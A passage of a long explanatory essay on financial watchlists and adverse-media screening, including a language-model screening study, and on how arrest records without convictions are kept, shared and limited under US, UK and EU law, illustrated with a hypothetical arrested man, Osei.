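When a name appears on six lists, five of them may have copied it from the first, so the six listings are not necessarily independent grounds for suspicion. Hisano, Iyetomi and Mizuno (2019), in *Identifying the Hierarchical Influence Structure Behind Smart Sanctions Using Network Analysis*, studied about 1,700 targeted sanctions lists from 73 countries and 12 international bodies, using data from Dow Jones, a competitor of World-Check.

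They added one to the weight of the connection from one issuer to another each time the second listed a name after the first had. They ignored names that both had listed on the same day. For example, if Switzerland listed 30 names before the EU did, the connection from Switzerland to the EU would have a weight of 30.

The researchers then gave each issuer a score, φ, chosen so that differences between scores would reproduce the flow of names as closely as possible. The scores account for a flow of *w*(φᵢ − φⱼ) from issuer *i* to issuer *j*, where *w* is the weight of the connection. Issuers that list names early score high, and followers score low. The remaining flow is circular, as when the EU follows Switzerland on some names, Switzerland follows Canada on others and Canada follows the EU on the rest.

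For terrorism lists generally, 98% of the flow ran down this hierarchy and almost none ran in circles. For lists aimed at al-Qaida, 79% ran down it. Switzerland scored above average in every category. Australia mostly followed others, and the EU often gathered names from several issuers at once.

If one government lists a person after another has, that does not prove it copied the listing. The two may have responded separately to the same bombing, and one may have a slower committee. UN member states must also carry out the Security Council's sanctions, so a later national listing may only fulfil that duty, without a fresh judgement about the evidence. That is still a reason not to count each list as independent evidence. OpenSanctions holds 6,482 entities from France's asset-freezing register, 6,448 from Monaco's and 6,271 from Belgium's. The totals are probably so close because the three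 registers repeat many of the same international designations.

Hisano and colleagues found that domestic wanted lists were mostly separate from other lists, since foreign issuers took little interest in them. But World-Check, a commercial database, combines more than 180 law enforcement lists and is sold in over 180 countries and territories, so a foreign bank can now find a name that interested no foreign government.

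### Searching the news

Banks also search the news for allegations, which the industry calls adverse media screening. In the simplest form, software looks for a name near words such as "fraud" or "arrested". World-Check has such a tool, which returns articles containing the customer's name or a similar one, and LSEG leaves the user to work out whether each article is about the customer. Many results are false positives, and three quarters of those surveyed for LSEG's *Data innovation and fighting fraud* called the number of false positives a substantial challenge, though LSEG sells products meant to reduce it.

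Screening systems can use language models to assess articles instead of counting words. Chernakov and colleagues built a system that asks a model whether each of the first ten results of a web search describes the right person, how negative it is, and how risky the reported activity is. The model then scores the risk of doing business with that person from 0 to 1 and gives a written justification. The researchers tested three models, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-Mini, on four groups.

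| Group | Mean risk score, lowest and highest of the three models |
|---|---|
| Much-published computer scientists | 0.015–0.029 |
| Politically exposed persons | 0.063–0.087 |
| People on regulators' lists | 0.167–0.179 |
| People on OFAC's sanctions list | 0.730–0.863 |

The groups come out in the expected order, and politicians score low, which suggests that the models did not treat public office as a sign of crime. But these scores are group averages, so they don't measure how many innocent people would have crossed a bank's threshold. The computer scientists were an easy test, because the web is full of pages about their research. The sanctioned group may have been easy too, since a search for a sanctioned person is likely to turn up the sanctions announcement.

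No group consisted of people who had been arrested and then released. As the researchers point out, a model can tell "arrested for fraud" from "arrested development". But an accurate article about an arrest remains accurate after the police drop the case. The system gives old articles the same weight as new ones, processes only English sources and can confuse people who share a name. Better models would make fewer reading mistakes, but they still could not find a report of Osei's release if no newspaper had printed one.

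### Finsbury Park Mosque and the exposed copy

The best-documented case of harm involves a north London mosque that was once notorious for extremism. The mosque had been run lawfully since new managers took over in 2005, but World-Check put the charity that operated it in the category "Terrorism", based on press reports and allegations from before the takeover.

In 2014 HSBC wrote that the mosque fell outside its "risk appetite" and that it would close the account, according to the law firm Brett Wilson (2017). Several other banks refused the mosque as a customer. The mosque learned of the World-Check profile only in June 2015, from the BBC, and sued for libel in March 2016. It eventually got an account with a Qatari bank, the Islington Tribune reported.

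Thomson Reuters settled in February 2017. The company admitted in a statement read in court that it had made a false allegation of continued connections to terrorism (Inforrm, *Statement in Open Court, World-Check database apologises to Mosque over "terrorism" allegation*, 2017). It apologised and paid damages, which IBTimes UK (2017) put at £10,000, plus costs. The mosque's lawyers said that 25 to 30 others who believed they were listed had contacted them.

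The settlement proves that the record was wrong, but not that it caused the closure. In the statement, that link is the mosque's inference, and HSBC's letter gave no such reason. HSBC also closed the accounts of other Muslim organisations and individuals at about that time, less than two years after its American settlement, so it may have been dropping customers it thought risky for several reasons. Even so, a terrorism label in a database that most large banks consulted would be a likely reason for the other refusals.

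In June 2016 a security researcher, Chris Vickery, found a third party's 2014 copy of Thomson Reuters' World-Check database unprotected on the internet. *Thomson Reuters World-Check Terrorist Database, Open For The World To View* (Dissent, 2016) published an analysis of it by the firm Risk Based Security. The copy had about 2.2 million records, including 76,890 under terrorism and about 425,000 in four crime categories. One sample entry noted a May 2011 arrest on suspicion of motor insurance fraud worth about 7.5 million yen, roughly $90,000 at the time. The published extract gave no outcome for the case, although the copy dated from about three years after the arrest.

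Journalists at Vice also found Wikipedia among the sources of many profiles, including 178 profiles of terrorism suspects, according to Middle East Eye's *London mosque case exposes pitfalls of 'terror list' database*. Thomson Reuters replied that it took risk allegations only from reputable sources and used blogs only to support details such as a date of birth. The practice it described is consistent with its rules, but the number of citations doesn't show whether researchers followed them.

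### Does the customer decide?

The companies respond to complaints by saying that they supply information and the customer makes the decision. LSEG forbids subscribers to rely on World-Check alone and tells them to verify what they find. Its competitor LexisNexis, which also lists people under investigation or suspicion, says that customers decide for themselves. This defence is partly true, since World-Check lists over two million politically exposed persons, and presumably most of them have bank accounts. The bank also knows things that the compiler doesn't, such as where the customer's money comes from.

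The answer is weaker for people listed over an allegation. The obvious way to verify the allegation is to ask the person concerned, but Patrick wrote in 2017 that World-Check's terms required subscribers to keep a listing secret, and that its reports carried a threat of legal action against any subscriber who told the subject. He also noted that a bank need not explain why it is closing an account. If those terms are applied strictly, the bank must check the allegation without asking the person most likely to have the missing document.

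The bank also has a financial reason to refuse Osei. An investigator's time may cost more than his account will ever earn, and refusing him carries almost no legal risk. Many banks buy the same database, so they may all refuse him even if each decides independently, as the mosque found. Leppan says people in this position call him, sometimes after losing an account over tenuous connections. He now campaigns against bad data of this kind and has an interest in the problem looking large. There are no public figures on how many listed people lose their accounts or how often a bank investigates an alert and keeps the customer.

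*Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) is part of the European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation. From July 2027, it will require banks that hold data on offences to have procedures for telling allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions apart, taking the presumption of innocence into account. If software plays a part in refusing a customer, a person must have a meaningful role in the decision, and the customer may obtain an explanation and challenge the decision. The right to an explanation does not cover reports of suspicious activity that the bank has sent to the authorities.

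## What an arrest without a conviction shows

Rules that make banks separate arrests from convictions work only if somebody recorded how each arrest ended, and often nobody did. Even when no conviction follows, a person who has been arrested is more likely to have offended, or to offend in future, than someone picked at random. How much more likely depends on the offence, the place, and what police and prosecutors did after the arrest.

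### How arrests end

California has counted the outcomes of adult felony arrests since 1982. It recorded 216,073 outcomes in 2025, according to the California Department of Justice's *Crime in California 2025* (2026). Courts convicted the defendant in 61.2% of cases and dismissed the charges or acquitted in 20.2%. Prosecutors rejected or otherwise resolved 15.9%, and police released the person arrested in the remaining 2.7%.

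The conviction rate was 54.7% in 1982, 71.0% in 2005 and about 60% for most of the 2020s. The recent fall does not necessarily mean that police are arresting more innocent people. The "dismissed" group includes defendants who completed a diversion programme, and in 2014 voters turned some felonies into misdemeanours, which changed the mix of cases. A conviction in these figures may be for a different offence from the one that led to the arrest.

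Policy can greatly change the outcomes of drug arrests like Martin Osei's. Davis Vanguard's *New York Cuts Drug Arrests, but Racial Inequities Remain* (2026) reports on a study of the years since 2000, which found that diversion-eligible felony drug arrests became much less likely to lead to a felony conviction. In New York City the share that did so dropped from 42% to 11%, and in the suburbs it went from 57% to 27%. New York's treatment courts may dismiss or reduce the charge if a defendant completes a programme, so someone who had the drugs can have the charge dismissed, as can someone who never had any.

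The figures for England and Wales are less complete. In 2003 a Home Office minister told Parliament that the government did not collect central figures on people arrested but not charged (Hansard, *HC Deb 03 April 2003 vol 402 c868W*, 2003). *Analysis of electronic custody record data in England and Wales* (Kemp, Kent and Farrall, 2023) gives a better picture, using 51,105 custody records that eight police forces made in March and September of 2019, 2020 and 2021. The police took no further action against 50% of adults and charged 35%. Another 6% received an out-of-court disposal, a penalty that normally requires an admission, and about 6% were still under investigation. A similar study of 2009 records found that police took no further action in 32% of cases and charged 49% of adults.

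More recent national figures cover only people whom the police released without an immediate decision. Of those whose bail ended in the year to March 2025, 60% faced no further action and 15% were charged, while police moved another 20% to "released under investigation", a status with no conditions or time limit. Of the people whose time in that status ended that year, 68% faced no further action and 22% were charged, according to the Home Office's *Police custody and pre-charge bail, year ending March 2025* (2026). These percentages leave out anyone charged on the day of arrest, so they overstate how often an arrest comes to nothing. Where police recorded the duration, 47% of those released under investigation remained under suspicion for more than six months and 16% for more than eighteen months.

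Official figures by offence type often count crimes instead of arrested people. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* gives a charge rate of 13.0% for offences involving a knife and 12.9% for those involving a gun. Many recorded crimes have no identified suspect, so neither figure shows how often an arrest for such an offence leads to a charge.

A case can also fail for reasons unrelated to guilt. A British government review, *Identifying factors associated with changes in charge volumes*, found that when police have more crimes to deal with they are less likely to bring charges, especially for less serious offences, and that extra investigators can lead to more charges. Whether the same evidence leads to a charge might therefore depend on how busy the police are. Criminal summonses, which are orders to come to court and not arrests, can also fail for reasons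 unrelated to guilt. In New York City, courts dismissed 69% of them in 2024 and convicted in 9%, Law360 reported. Over 65% of the dismissals were due to paperwork errors or to summonses that did not set out enough facts.

This supports Laudan's point that the lack of a conviction does not establish innocence. But a bank can't use it to determine which of the released people are guilty.

### Why records lack the ending

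American police usually send an arrested person's fingerprints to a state repository, which opens or updates a criminal history. A different office has to report the outcome later. *Survey of State Criminal History Information Systems, 2022* (Goggins and DeBacco, 2024) reports that states had a final outcome for an average of 73% of the arrests in their databases, up from 69% in SEARCH's 2020 edition. For arrests in the previous five years the average was 65%, no doubt partly because some of those cases were still open.

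The averages conceal very large differences between states.

| State | All arrests with a recorded outcome | Arrests in the past five years |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 98% | 85% |
| New York | 94% | 89% |
| Texas | 79% | 85% |
| California | 63% | 53% |
| Alabama | 36% | 13% |
| Mississippi | 17% | 6% |

Even these percentages may be too high, because 30 states count an arrest as complete once they can attach any outcome to it. Another 19 wait until every charge has an outcome.

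When a court clerk reports an acquittal to the state's criminal records repository, the repository may not be able to tell which arrest it belongs to if the arrest number is missing or the name differs. Twenty-two states said they could not link at least 10% of the outcomes they received to an arrest, and in 11 states the figure was at least 25%. Some repositories telephone the court, while others reject the result or put it in a holding file and take no further action. Many police forces also release people with a citation without taking fingerprints, so there may be no arrest entry to link the result to.

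Other outcomes are recorded late. Courts' felony results reach the repository within a day in 16 states but take more than a year in Indiana. Twenty-seven states together had over 4.2 million court outcomes waiting to be entered. Mississippi blamed its very low figures on untrained clerks, staff turnover, illegible handwriting and a court computer system with no link to the repository.

The outcome of Osei's case is especially easy to leave out of state records because no court handled it. The state can't record the decision not to charge him unless the police or the prosecutor reports it, and only 35 states said they receive outcomes from local prosecutors. His record could show an arrest for cocaine with no outcome listed for the rest of his life.

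Records in England and Wales have similar gaps. The Home Office had no outcome data for a quarter of the people whose release under investigation ended in the year to March 2025, and several forces could not extract the information from their own systems. Kemp and colleagues want the law to make forces record case outcomes electronically.

### One thousand listed people

Suppose a data company lists 1,000 Californians because police arrested them for felonies, and their cases end at the state's 2025 rates. Courts will convict 612 of them. Of the other 388, courts will acquit 202 or dismiss their cases, prosecutors will reject or otherwise resolve the cases of 159, and police will release 27. If the company labels everyone on the list "criminal", it will apply that label to 388 people whom no court found guilty in that case.

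At the rates in Kemp and colleagues' sample from England and Wales, police would charge about 347 of every 1,000 adults and give about 63 an out-of-court disposal. Even if courts convicted everyone charged, about 590 would have neither a conviction nor an out-of-court disposal.

In practice the company knows less than this, because it can't see how every arrest ended. California's repository has an outcome for 63% of its arrests. At that rate, 630 of the same 1,000 people would have a known outcome, with 386 convicted and 244 not, and 370 would have no recorded outcome. The true number of convictions could be anywhere from 386, if none of those 370 were convicted, to 756, if all of them were. This is only an illustration, since the 63% covers old and minor arrests as well as recent felonies, but it shows why a bank shouldn't treat a missing outcome as either guilt or innocence.

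### Where police look

Police can arrest people only for conduct they find out about. The number of arrests in a place therefore depends both on how much crime there is and on how likely a crime is to lead to an arrest.

Imagine two neighbourhoods of 1,000 people, each with 100 people who carry illegal drugs. Police search 400 people at random in the first neighbourhood and 100 in the second, and arrest everyone they find with drugs. They will make about 40 arrests in the first and 10 in the second. Every arrest is justified, but the first neighbourhood now has about four times as many people with drug arrest records, even though carrying drugs is equally common in both.

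Real policing changes this much over time. Police in England and Wales searched people 528,582 times in the year to March 2025, about a third of the peak in 2009, according to the Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* (2025). In California the arrest rate for felony drug offences rose 44.7% between 2024 and 2025. Drug use is unlikely to have risen nearly that much in a year, so changes in law and enforcement probably account for most of the increase.

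Unequal policing can produce unequal arrest records. In the year to March 2023, police in England and Wales arrested black people at 2.2 times the rate of white people (20.4 against 9.4 arrests per 1,000), according to the government website Ethnicity facts and figures. The gap alone does not show how much is due to policing and how much to differences in offending, which may result from age, poverty and where people live.

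Researchers have tried to separate the effects of offending and policing on arrests by comparing arrests with the crimes that victims report in surveys. In American surveys, the racial make-up of violent offenders roughly matches that of people arrested for violent crime. Many criminologists have therefore treated arrests for violence as a fairly unbiased measure of offending. They have treated arrests for drug or traffic offences as a poor measure, because these depend more on where officers patrol.

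Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues tested the first half of that view in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021). They used about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 American states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as black or white. For each type of crime, they calculated the share of incidents in which police arrested the offender.

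| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Police were less likely to arrest black offenders than white offenders, mostly because of where the simple assaults took place. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of these assaults, and 89% of the offenders were black. In and around Nashville, they made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were black. Within each city, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates.

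Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with black victims, or that black residents with good reason to distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data cannot show which explanation is right because they do not record how far witnesses cooperated. The researchers also built a statistical model to isolate the effect of race, but its estimate changed with the sample of crimes, sometimes switching from positive to negative. They therefore warn against drawing causal conclusions from it.

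The study covers only crimes that police knew about, so the true arrest rates are probably lower. Some agencies may not report incidents that end without an arrest, which would make their rates look high. The figures also count everyone arrested as the offender, although some were surely innocent.

That last assumption matters for watchlists. The study measures how often a crime leads to an arrest, whereas a bank looking at Osei wants to know how often an arrested person committed a crime. Still, the study shows that the same act can leave a record in one place and none in another. Simple assaults led to arrest less than 35% of the time in Arkansas and 82% in Vermont. A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Only about a quarter of reported rapes in the data led to an arrest, so a list based on arrests would miss most of the offenders.

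### Does one arrest predict another?

Supporters of wide lists can reply that an arrest record can be useful without proving guilt. A detective investigating a burglary with a hundred possible suspects will reasonably start with those arrested for burglary before.

The statistics support the detective's view. In 2022 American states received fingerprints for more than 5.2 million arrested people, and Goggins and DeBacco report that about 1.4 million of them were being arrested for the first time, so roughly 73% had an earlier arrest. *Employer aversion to criminal records* (Sugie and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that about 25% of American adults had an arrest or conviction record in 2014. Together these figures imply that someone with a record was about eight times as likely to be arrested in 2022 as someone without one. The calculation is crude because it ignores age and sex, and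 young men are more likely than other people both to have records and to be arrested, but the difference is still large. In England and Wales, police detained 21% of the people in their custody figures at least twice in the year to March 2025, although some of the repeat detentions may have concerned the same case.

These figures are good evidence that arrests cluster in a small part of the population, but much weaker evidence about unconvicted suspects, because they mix them with convicted people, some of whom have many convictions. Most of the predictive power could come from long records of burglary convictions, and very little from single dropped cases. To find out, researchers would have to follow people whose only arrest ended without a conviction and compare them with similar people who had never been arrested.

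Police activity affects both the arrests used to make a prediction and the later arrests used to check it. Suppose the same people in the two imaginary neighbourhoods carry drugs the following year and police keep searching at the same rates. A carrier has a 40% chance of another arrest in the first neighbourhood and a 10% chance in the second. An analyst would correctly predict more arrests in the first neighbourhood, but would be wrong to conclude that its residents commit more crime. Checking the prediction against later arrests would not reveal the mistake, because those arrests result from the same pattern of searches. Police may also pay more attention to people they already know, so the first arrest could help cause the second.

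Arrest history is therefore a reasonable guide to where an investigation might start, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous someone is. Police risk scores based on arrest history have the same weakness. Predicting danger from arrests is even less useful to a bank, because most arrests have little to do with money laundering. In New York, for instance, the great majority of arrests are for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, according to the Vera Institute of Justice's *New York Criminal Justice System Data Hub*.

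### What the record costs

The benefit of keeping an arrest on file has to be weighed against the harm to the person. That harm is hard to measure from ordinary data, because people with arrest records differ in many ways from people without them. Researchers can instead run an experiment in which the record is the only planned difference.

For *The Edge of Stigma* (2014), Uggen, Vuolo, Lageson and colleagues sent matched pairs of young men, either both black or both white, to apply for 300 entry-level jobs in Minnesota. One man in each pair reported an arrest for disorderly conduct that had not led to a conviction, and the other reported no record. Employers called back the men with the arrest about 4 percentage points less often, and the gap was similar for black and white applicants.

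A four-point difference over 300 jobs is about a dozen callbacks, so the true effect could be somewhat larger or smaller. The penalty is also much smaller than the one for a serious record. In an earlier experiment of the same kind, Pager (2002) found that employers were a third to a half as likely to consider applicants with a criminal record as equivalent applicants without one. Employers seem to distinguish between an arrest and a serious record, at least when the arrest is minor and the applicant is there to explain it.

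Osei might do worse than the men in Minnesota. An arrest over cocaine sounds more serious than one for disorderly conduct, and a bank that finds it in a database may never ask him about it. The experiment also measured the effect on a single application. Someone applying for dozens of jobs faces the penalty each time, and Sugie and colleagues note that the hiring penalties of a criminal record last long after any formal punishment has ended.

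A state can reduce this harm by sealing the record, which hides it from most users, or by expunging it, which usually means deleting it. Forty-eight states and the District of Columbia have rules for one or both. Goggins and DeBacco report that in 2022 the states that track these numbers sealed nearly 1.2 million records and expunged over 414,000.

The Minnesota experiment gives a rough idea of how much sealing would help someone with one minor arrest, since the men in the comparison group had nothing to disclose. Sealing that worked perfectly would restore about four callbacks per hundred applications. Sealing a serious record could help the person far more, but it could also do far more harm to an employer with a legitimate reason to know about it.

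Sealing also protects people across state lines better than a milder restriction does. Under an agreement that 35 states had joined by July 2023, a state that receives a background check request from another member must send everything except sealed records, even if its own law would forbid releasing the information at home. The requesting state's law then governs how the information is used. If a state only bars its own employers from seeing arrests without convictions, employers in other member states may still see them.

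But sealing affects only the copies the state controls. If a newspaper named Osei the morning after his arrest and World-Check's researchers picked up the story, a judge's order sealing the police record would not by itself change the World-Check entry his bank reads.

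## The presumption of innocence and the law on police records

Martin Osei might do better to try to stop the police from spreading word of his arrest, but in an American court he would probably lose because of an earlier case involving shoplifting.

### Paul v. Davis and the stigma-plus rule

In June 1971 police in Louisville, Kentucky, arrested Edward Charles Davis III, a newspaper photographer, for shoplifting. He pleaded not guilty, and the court shelved the charge without deciding it. Late in 1972 the city and county police chiefs sent about 800 merchants a five-page flyer of mug shots to warn them about thieves before Christmas. Each page was headed "Active Shoplifters", and the flyer included Davis's name and photograph. A judge dismissed the charge soon afterwards. Davis's supervisor heard his side and let him keep his job, but warned that he "had best not find himself in a similar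 situation".

Davis sued the police chiefs under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law (a fair procedure). He lost by five votes to three in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Paul v. Davis* (1976). Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the majority that reputation alone is neither liberty nor property. Davis could sue for defamation in Kentucky's courts. If injury to reputation were enough, Rehnquist argued, anyone police publicly named as responsible for a crime could bring a constitutional claim, and so could anyone an official had injured in some other way.

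Five years earlier the Court had seemed to take the opposite view. Wisconsin officials could "post" the names of heavy drinkers, which made it a crime to sell them alcohol, and the Court ruled that a person must get notice and a hearing first. Rehnquist explained the ruling on the ground that posting both shamed the woman who sued and took away her legal right to buy a drink.

Lawyers call the resulting test "stigma-plus". A person must show damage to reputation (the stigma) together with the loss of a legal right or status (the plus), such as a government job or a place at a public school. Suppose police sent Osei's photograph to every landlord in the city under the heading "Drug Dealers". He would have the stigma but probably not the plus, even if no landlord would rent to him, because each refusal would be a private decision. If a city rule barred everyone on the list from public housing,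 he would have both. Travellers who sue over the No Fly List are better placed than Davis because the government itself stops them from flying. But even someone who passes the test wins only a fair procedure, and officials may keep the entry after a hearing.

Davis also claimed a right to privacy. The Court rejected that claim too, holding that its privacy cases do not stop a state from publicising an official act such as an arrest.

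The ruling has a practical justification, since police sometimes need to warn the public quickly and could not hold a hearing before naming an armed fugitive. This reason hardly applies to Davis, whom the police had arrested almost eighteen months before they sent out the flyer. In dissent, Justice William Brennan wrote that the decision let police brand innocent people as criminals without a trial, which made the safeguards of a criminal trial "a sham". He added that the majority had not checked whether Kentucky's rules on official immunity would block the defamation claim it was recommending. Many scholars agreed with him. A law review article by Mitnick collects their reactions, one of which calls the decision among the "most peculiar opinions in due process jurisprudence". The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless reaffirmed the rule in *Siegert v. Gilley* in 1991.

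### S. and Marper: DNA and fingerprints

European judges start from a different right, the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A public authority can interfere with it just by storing information about someone, so a claimant does not need to have lost a job or a licence.

The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008). In January 2001 English police arrested S., a boy of eleven, and charged him with attempted robbery. A court acquitted him that June. In March 2001 police arrested Michael Marper on a charge of harassing his partner, but the couple reconciled and prosecutors dropped the case. The police had taken fingerprints and DNA samples from both and refused to destroy them.

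Until 2001 the police had to destroy the DNA samples of people who were not convicted. Parliament changed the law after public anger over two cases in which DNA linked one man to a rape and another to a murder, but prosecutors could not use the matches because the earlier cases against the men had ended without a conviction.

The British government had a serious argument for keeping all these records. By September 2005 the national DNA database held 181,000 profiles that police would have had to destroy under the old law. Of these, 8,251 (about 4.6%) had since matched crime-scene material, in connection with 13,079 offences, including 109 murders and 116 rapes. The government added that it kept the profiles to enlarge the database, not because it still suspected anyone, and that a profile affected its owner only if it matched.

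Lord Justice Waller, one of the English judges who had heard the case earlier, thought blanket retention was the kinder policy because it did not single out particular acquitted people. If police kept samples only from those who seemed less than fully innocent, those people could fairly say that the police were branding them.

The Strasbourg judges accepted that the larger database had helped to solve crimes, but doubted that the figures proved as much as the government claimed. The totals did not show how many matches had led to convictions, or how many convictions had depended on keeping unconvicted people's DNA. In most of the government's examples, a newly arrested suspect's DNA had matched a stain from an older crime, so police could have found the match by checking the sample once and then destroying it. Four examples were stronger, because the kept profiles of unconvicted suspects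 had matched stains from later rapes. But those matches came within two years, so they are better evidence for keeping DNA for a limited time than for keeping it forever.

The court objected mainly that the power was "blanket and indiscriminate". Police could keep material from people of any age arrested for almost any offence, with no time limit and no independent review. No other country in the Council of Europe went so far. Even Scotland kept unconvicted people's DNA only if they were adults charged with violent or sexual offences, and normally for three years. The judges held that the English rules violated Article 8.

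The court treated the presumption of innocence as one factor in its judgment about privacy. The Council of Europe's *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* quotes the court's particular concern about stigma, because people entitled to the presumption "are treated in the same way as convicted persons". The court did not hold that keeping a sample declares anyone guilty, and a state can still keep unconvicted people's DNA if it distinguishes between serious and minor cases, sets time limits and allows independent review.

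Parliament responded with the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, which broadly follows the Scottish model. Police in England and Wales must normally delete the DNA profile and fingerprints of someone arrested for a minor offence and not convicted. If someone was charged with a serious violent or sexual offence but not convicted, police may keep both for three years, and a court may add two more. Police may keep a convicted adult's DNA profile and fingerprints indefinitely. If Osei's arrest for possessing cocaine had happened in Leeds, the police would normally have to delete his fingerprints and DNA profile, but the Act would not make them delete the arrest record or his photograph.

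### Custody photographs in 2026

Photographs have had weaker protection. In 2012 the High Court ruled that London's Metropolitan Police acted unlawfully by keeping photographs of unconvicted people under its retention policy, according to the Home Office's *Custody Image Review* (2017). The force had been following national guidance, so the ruling had implications for other forces too.

The government took until 2017 to finish that review. It recommended that unconvicted people should be able to apply for deletion, and that police should agree unless they had an exceptional reason to refuse. It did not recommend automatic deletion, partly because the Police National Database does not link photographs to crime records, as Biometric Update's *UK police told to remove images of innocent people from police database* explains. Without that link, police could not simply search for everyone whose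 case had ended without a conviction. Unconvicted people therefore have to know about the photograph and their right to apply for its deletion, and then write to the police.

Few people seem likely to do all that. In February 2023 the biometrics commissioner, an independent official who oversaw police use of such data, estimated that the database held "probably several million" photographs unlawfully, Computer Weekly reported. The commissioner's report for the year to March 2024 found that forces were still keeping and using photographs of people who had not been charged or summonsed, possibly including for facial recognition. Police and the Home Office had started a national programme in October 2023 to make forces handle the photographs consistently.

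In 2026, fourteen years after the High Court ruling, unconvicted people still had to apply to have their photographs deleted. In *Police Custody*, a written answer to Parliament in May, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026) said that forces should keep photographs only where necessary and proportionate, and that people could apply for deletion. She promised a new legal framework for police use of biometrics, meaning body measurements that identify a person.

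Meanwhile the photographs have become far more useful to police. Officers in England and Wales now run more than 25,000 searches a month in which software compares an image, perhaps from a security camera, with custody photographs, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*. In 2012 an officer would usually have needed some reason to look at Osei's photograph, but software can now compare it with pictures of suspects in crimes that have nothing to do with him.

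The government argues that this is worth it. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* describes facial recognition as a valuable tool against serious crime. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, a Home Office survey found 64% of the public in favour of police use and 11% against. But people who support the technology may not want released suspects' photographs included in the searches, and a force could delete those and keep searching the rest. In its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, the civil liberties group Statewatch argues that live cameras reverse the presumption of innocence by checking every passer-by against custody photographs. That complaint concerns passers-by, who are checked for a moment, whereas an unconvicted person in the database may face comparison for years.

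### The EU duty to separate categories

English law since Marper has mostly dealt with how long police may keep a record. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), which governs how police and prosecutors use personal data, also requires authorities to distinguish clearly between different groups of people "where applicable and as far as possible" (Article 6). Member states had to put the directive into national law by May 2018.

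| Group named in Article 6 | Who might belong to it in Osei's story |
|---|---|
| People whom there are serious grounds to believe have committed or are about to commit a crime | The driver, once detectives have strong evidence of dealing |
| People convicted of a crime | The driver, after a guilty verdict |
| Victims and possible victims | Someone the driver threatened over a debt |
| Others, such as witnesses, informants, and contacts or associates of suspects and convicts | Osei, as a colleague who accepted a lift |

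The four groups are examples, so a country may add others. None of them fits a former suspect well. Osei may have counted as a suspect on the night of his arrest, but after releasing him without charge, the police may no longer have "serious grounds" to suspect him. The closest remaining group is "contacts or associates", which describes his relationship to the driver but leaves out his arrest and release.

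Article 7 of the European Union text adds a duty to separate facts from personal assessments, again "as far as possible". Another force reading a file should be able to tell that "Officers found cocaine in the car" is a fact and "Osei probably carries drugs for the driver" is a detective's opinion. Authorities must also take reasonable steps not to pass on data that are inaccurate, incomplete or out of date. An arrest entry with no case outcome seems to be incomplete.

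The qualifying words are needed because a gang member can be a suspect in one stabbing and the victim of another, and early in an investigation police may not know which witnesses are lying. But the words also give a careless force an excuse not to separate the groups. In *JH v Policejní prezidium* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that the duty is not absolute and depends partly on the purpose of the records. It also explained that police must separate the groups so that people do not all face the same degree of interference with their data, regardless of criminal status. Labelling people correctly does not achieve this if the force then treats them all identically.

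In 2016, Czech police took fingerprints, DNA and photographs from JH, a public official, despite his objections, and a court later convicted him of misconduct in office. The judges ruled that a country need not set a maximum period for storing such data, as long as police regularly review whether keeping them is strictly necessary. Czech police must carry out this review at least every three years, and the Czech courts will decide whether that is often enough.

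Under the judgment, if someone's criminal status changes in a way that is relevant to why the police hold their data, the police must review the data within a reasonable time. This matters more to people without convictions than it did to JH, because an acquittal or a dropped charge would presumably count. The outcome of the case should itself trigger a review, which an ordinary expiry date doesn't provide, but this only works if the police hear about the outcome. The Court of Justice of the European Union had already ruled in January 2024 that police may not store even a convicted person's data until death without reviewing whether they still need it.

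A French case raised the question at the point of arrest. In May 2020 police in Paris detained a climate activist over a demonstration held without prior notice. He gave his name but refused to be fingerprinted or photographed. A court acquitted him of organising the demonstration but fined him €300 for the refusal. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-371/24* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that reasonable suspicion is not enough by itself to justify taking biometric data. Police must decide in each case whether they strictly need it and state their reasons, if only briefly. If they didn't need it, a court cannot punish the person for refusing.

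This ruling is compatible with the one in JH's case, even though the judges there accepted a Czech law that covered everyone suspected of an intentional crime. That law allowed police to take the data but did not oblige them to, and Czech courts required them to consider the seriousness of the offence and the person's history. A law that makes collection routine breaches the directive. eucrim's *ECJ Clarifies Limits on Police Collection of Suspects' Biometrics* predicts effects well beyond France, because police in many countries take fingerprints and photographs after every arrest.

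### Offence data held by employers and companies

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers banks, employers and data companies, which the directive does not. Its Article 10 allows an organisation to process data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. For years it was unclear whether this rule covered people who were only ever suspects.

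The answer came in June 2026, in a case very like Osei's. Ten years earlier, Bulgarian police had arrested one of their own officers at a staff meeting on suspicion of robbery. The victims did not recognise him, his fingerprints were not on their belongings, and he was free after 24 hours. Prosecutors never charged him, but the interior ministry repeatedly refused him promotion because his personnel file still recorded that he had been a suspect, according to the *Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) of ICTRecht, a Dutch legal consultancy.

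The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026) summarises the ruling as applying Article 10 to such data even though nobody established that the officer had committed the offence. The GDPR governed the file because the ministry was using it to manage staff, even though the information came from police investigators. The ministry may still be able to keep the file if a clear and foreseeable law requires it to and the requirement is proportionate to a public interest such as honest policing. The Bulgarian court must decide whether those conditions are met. The Court of Justice did not think it self-evident that the ministry needed the data once the investigation had stopped without incriminating evidence.

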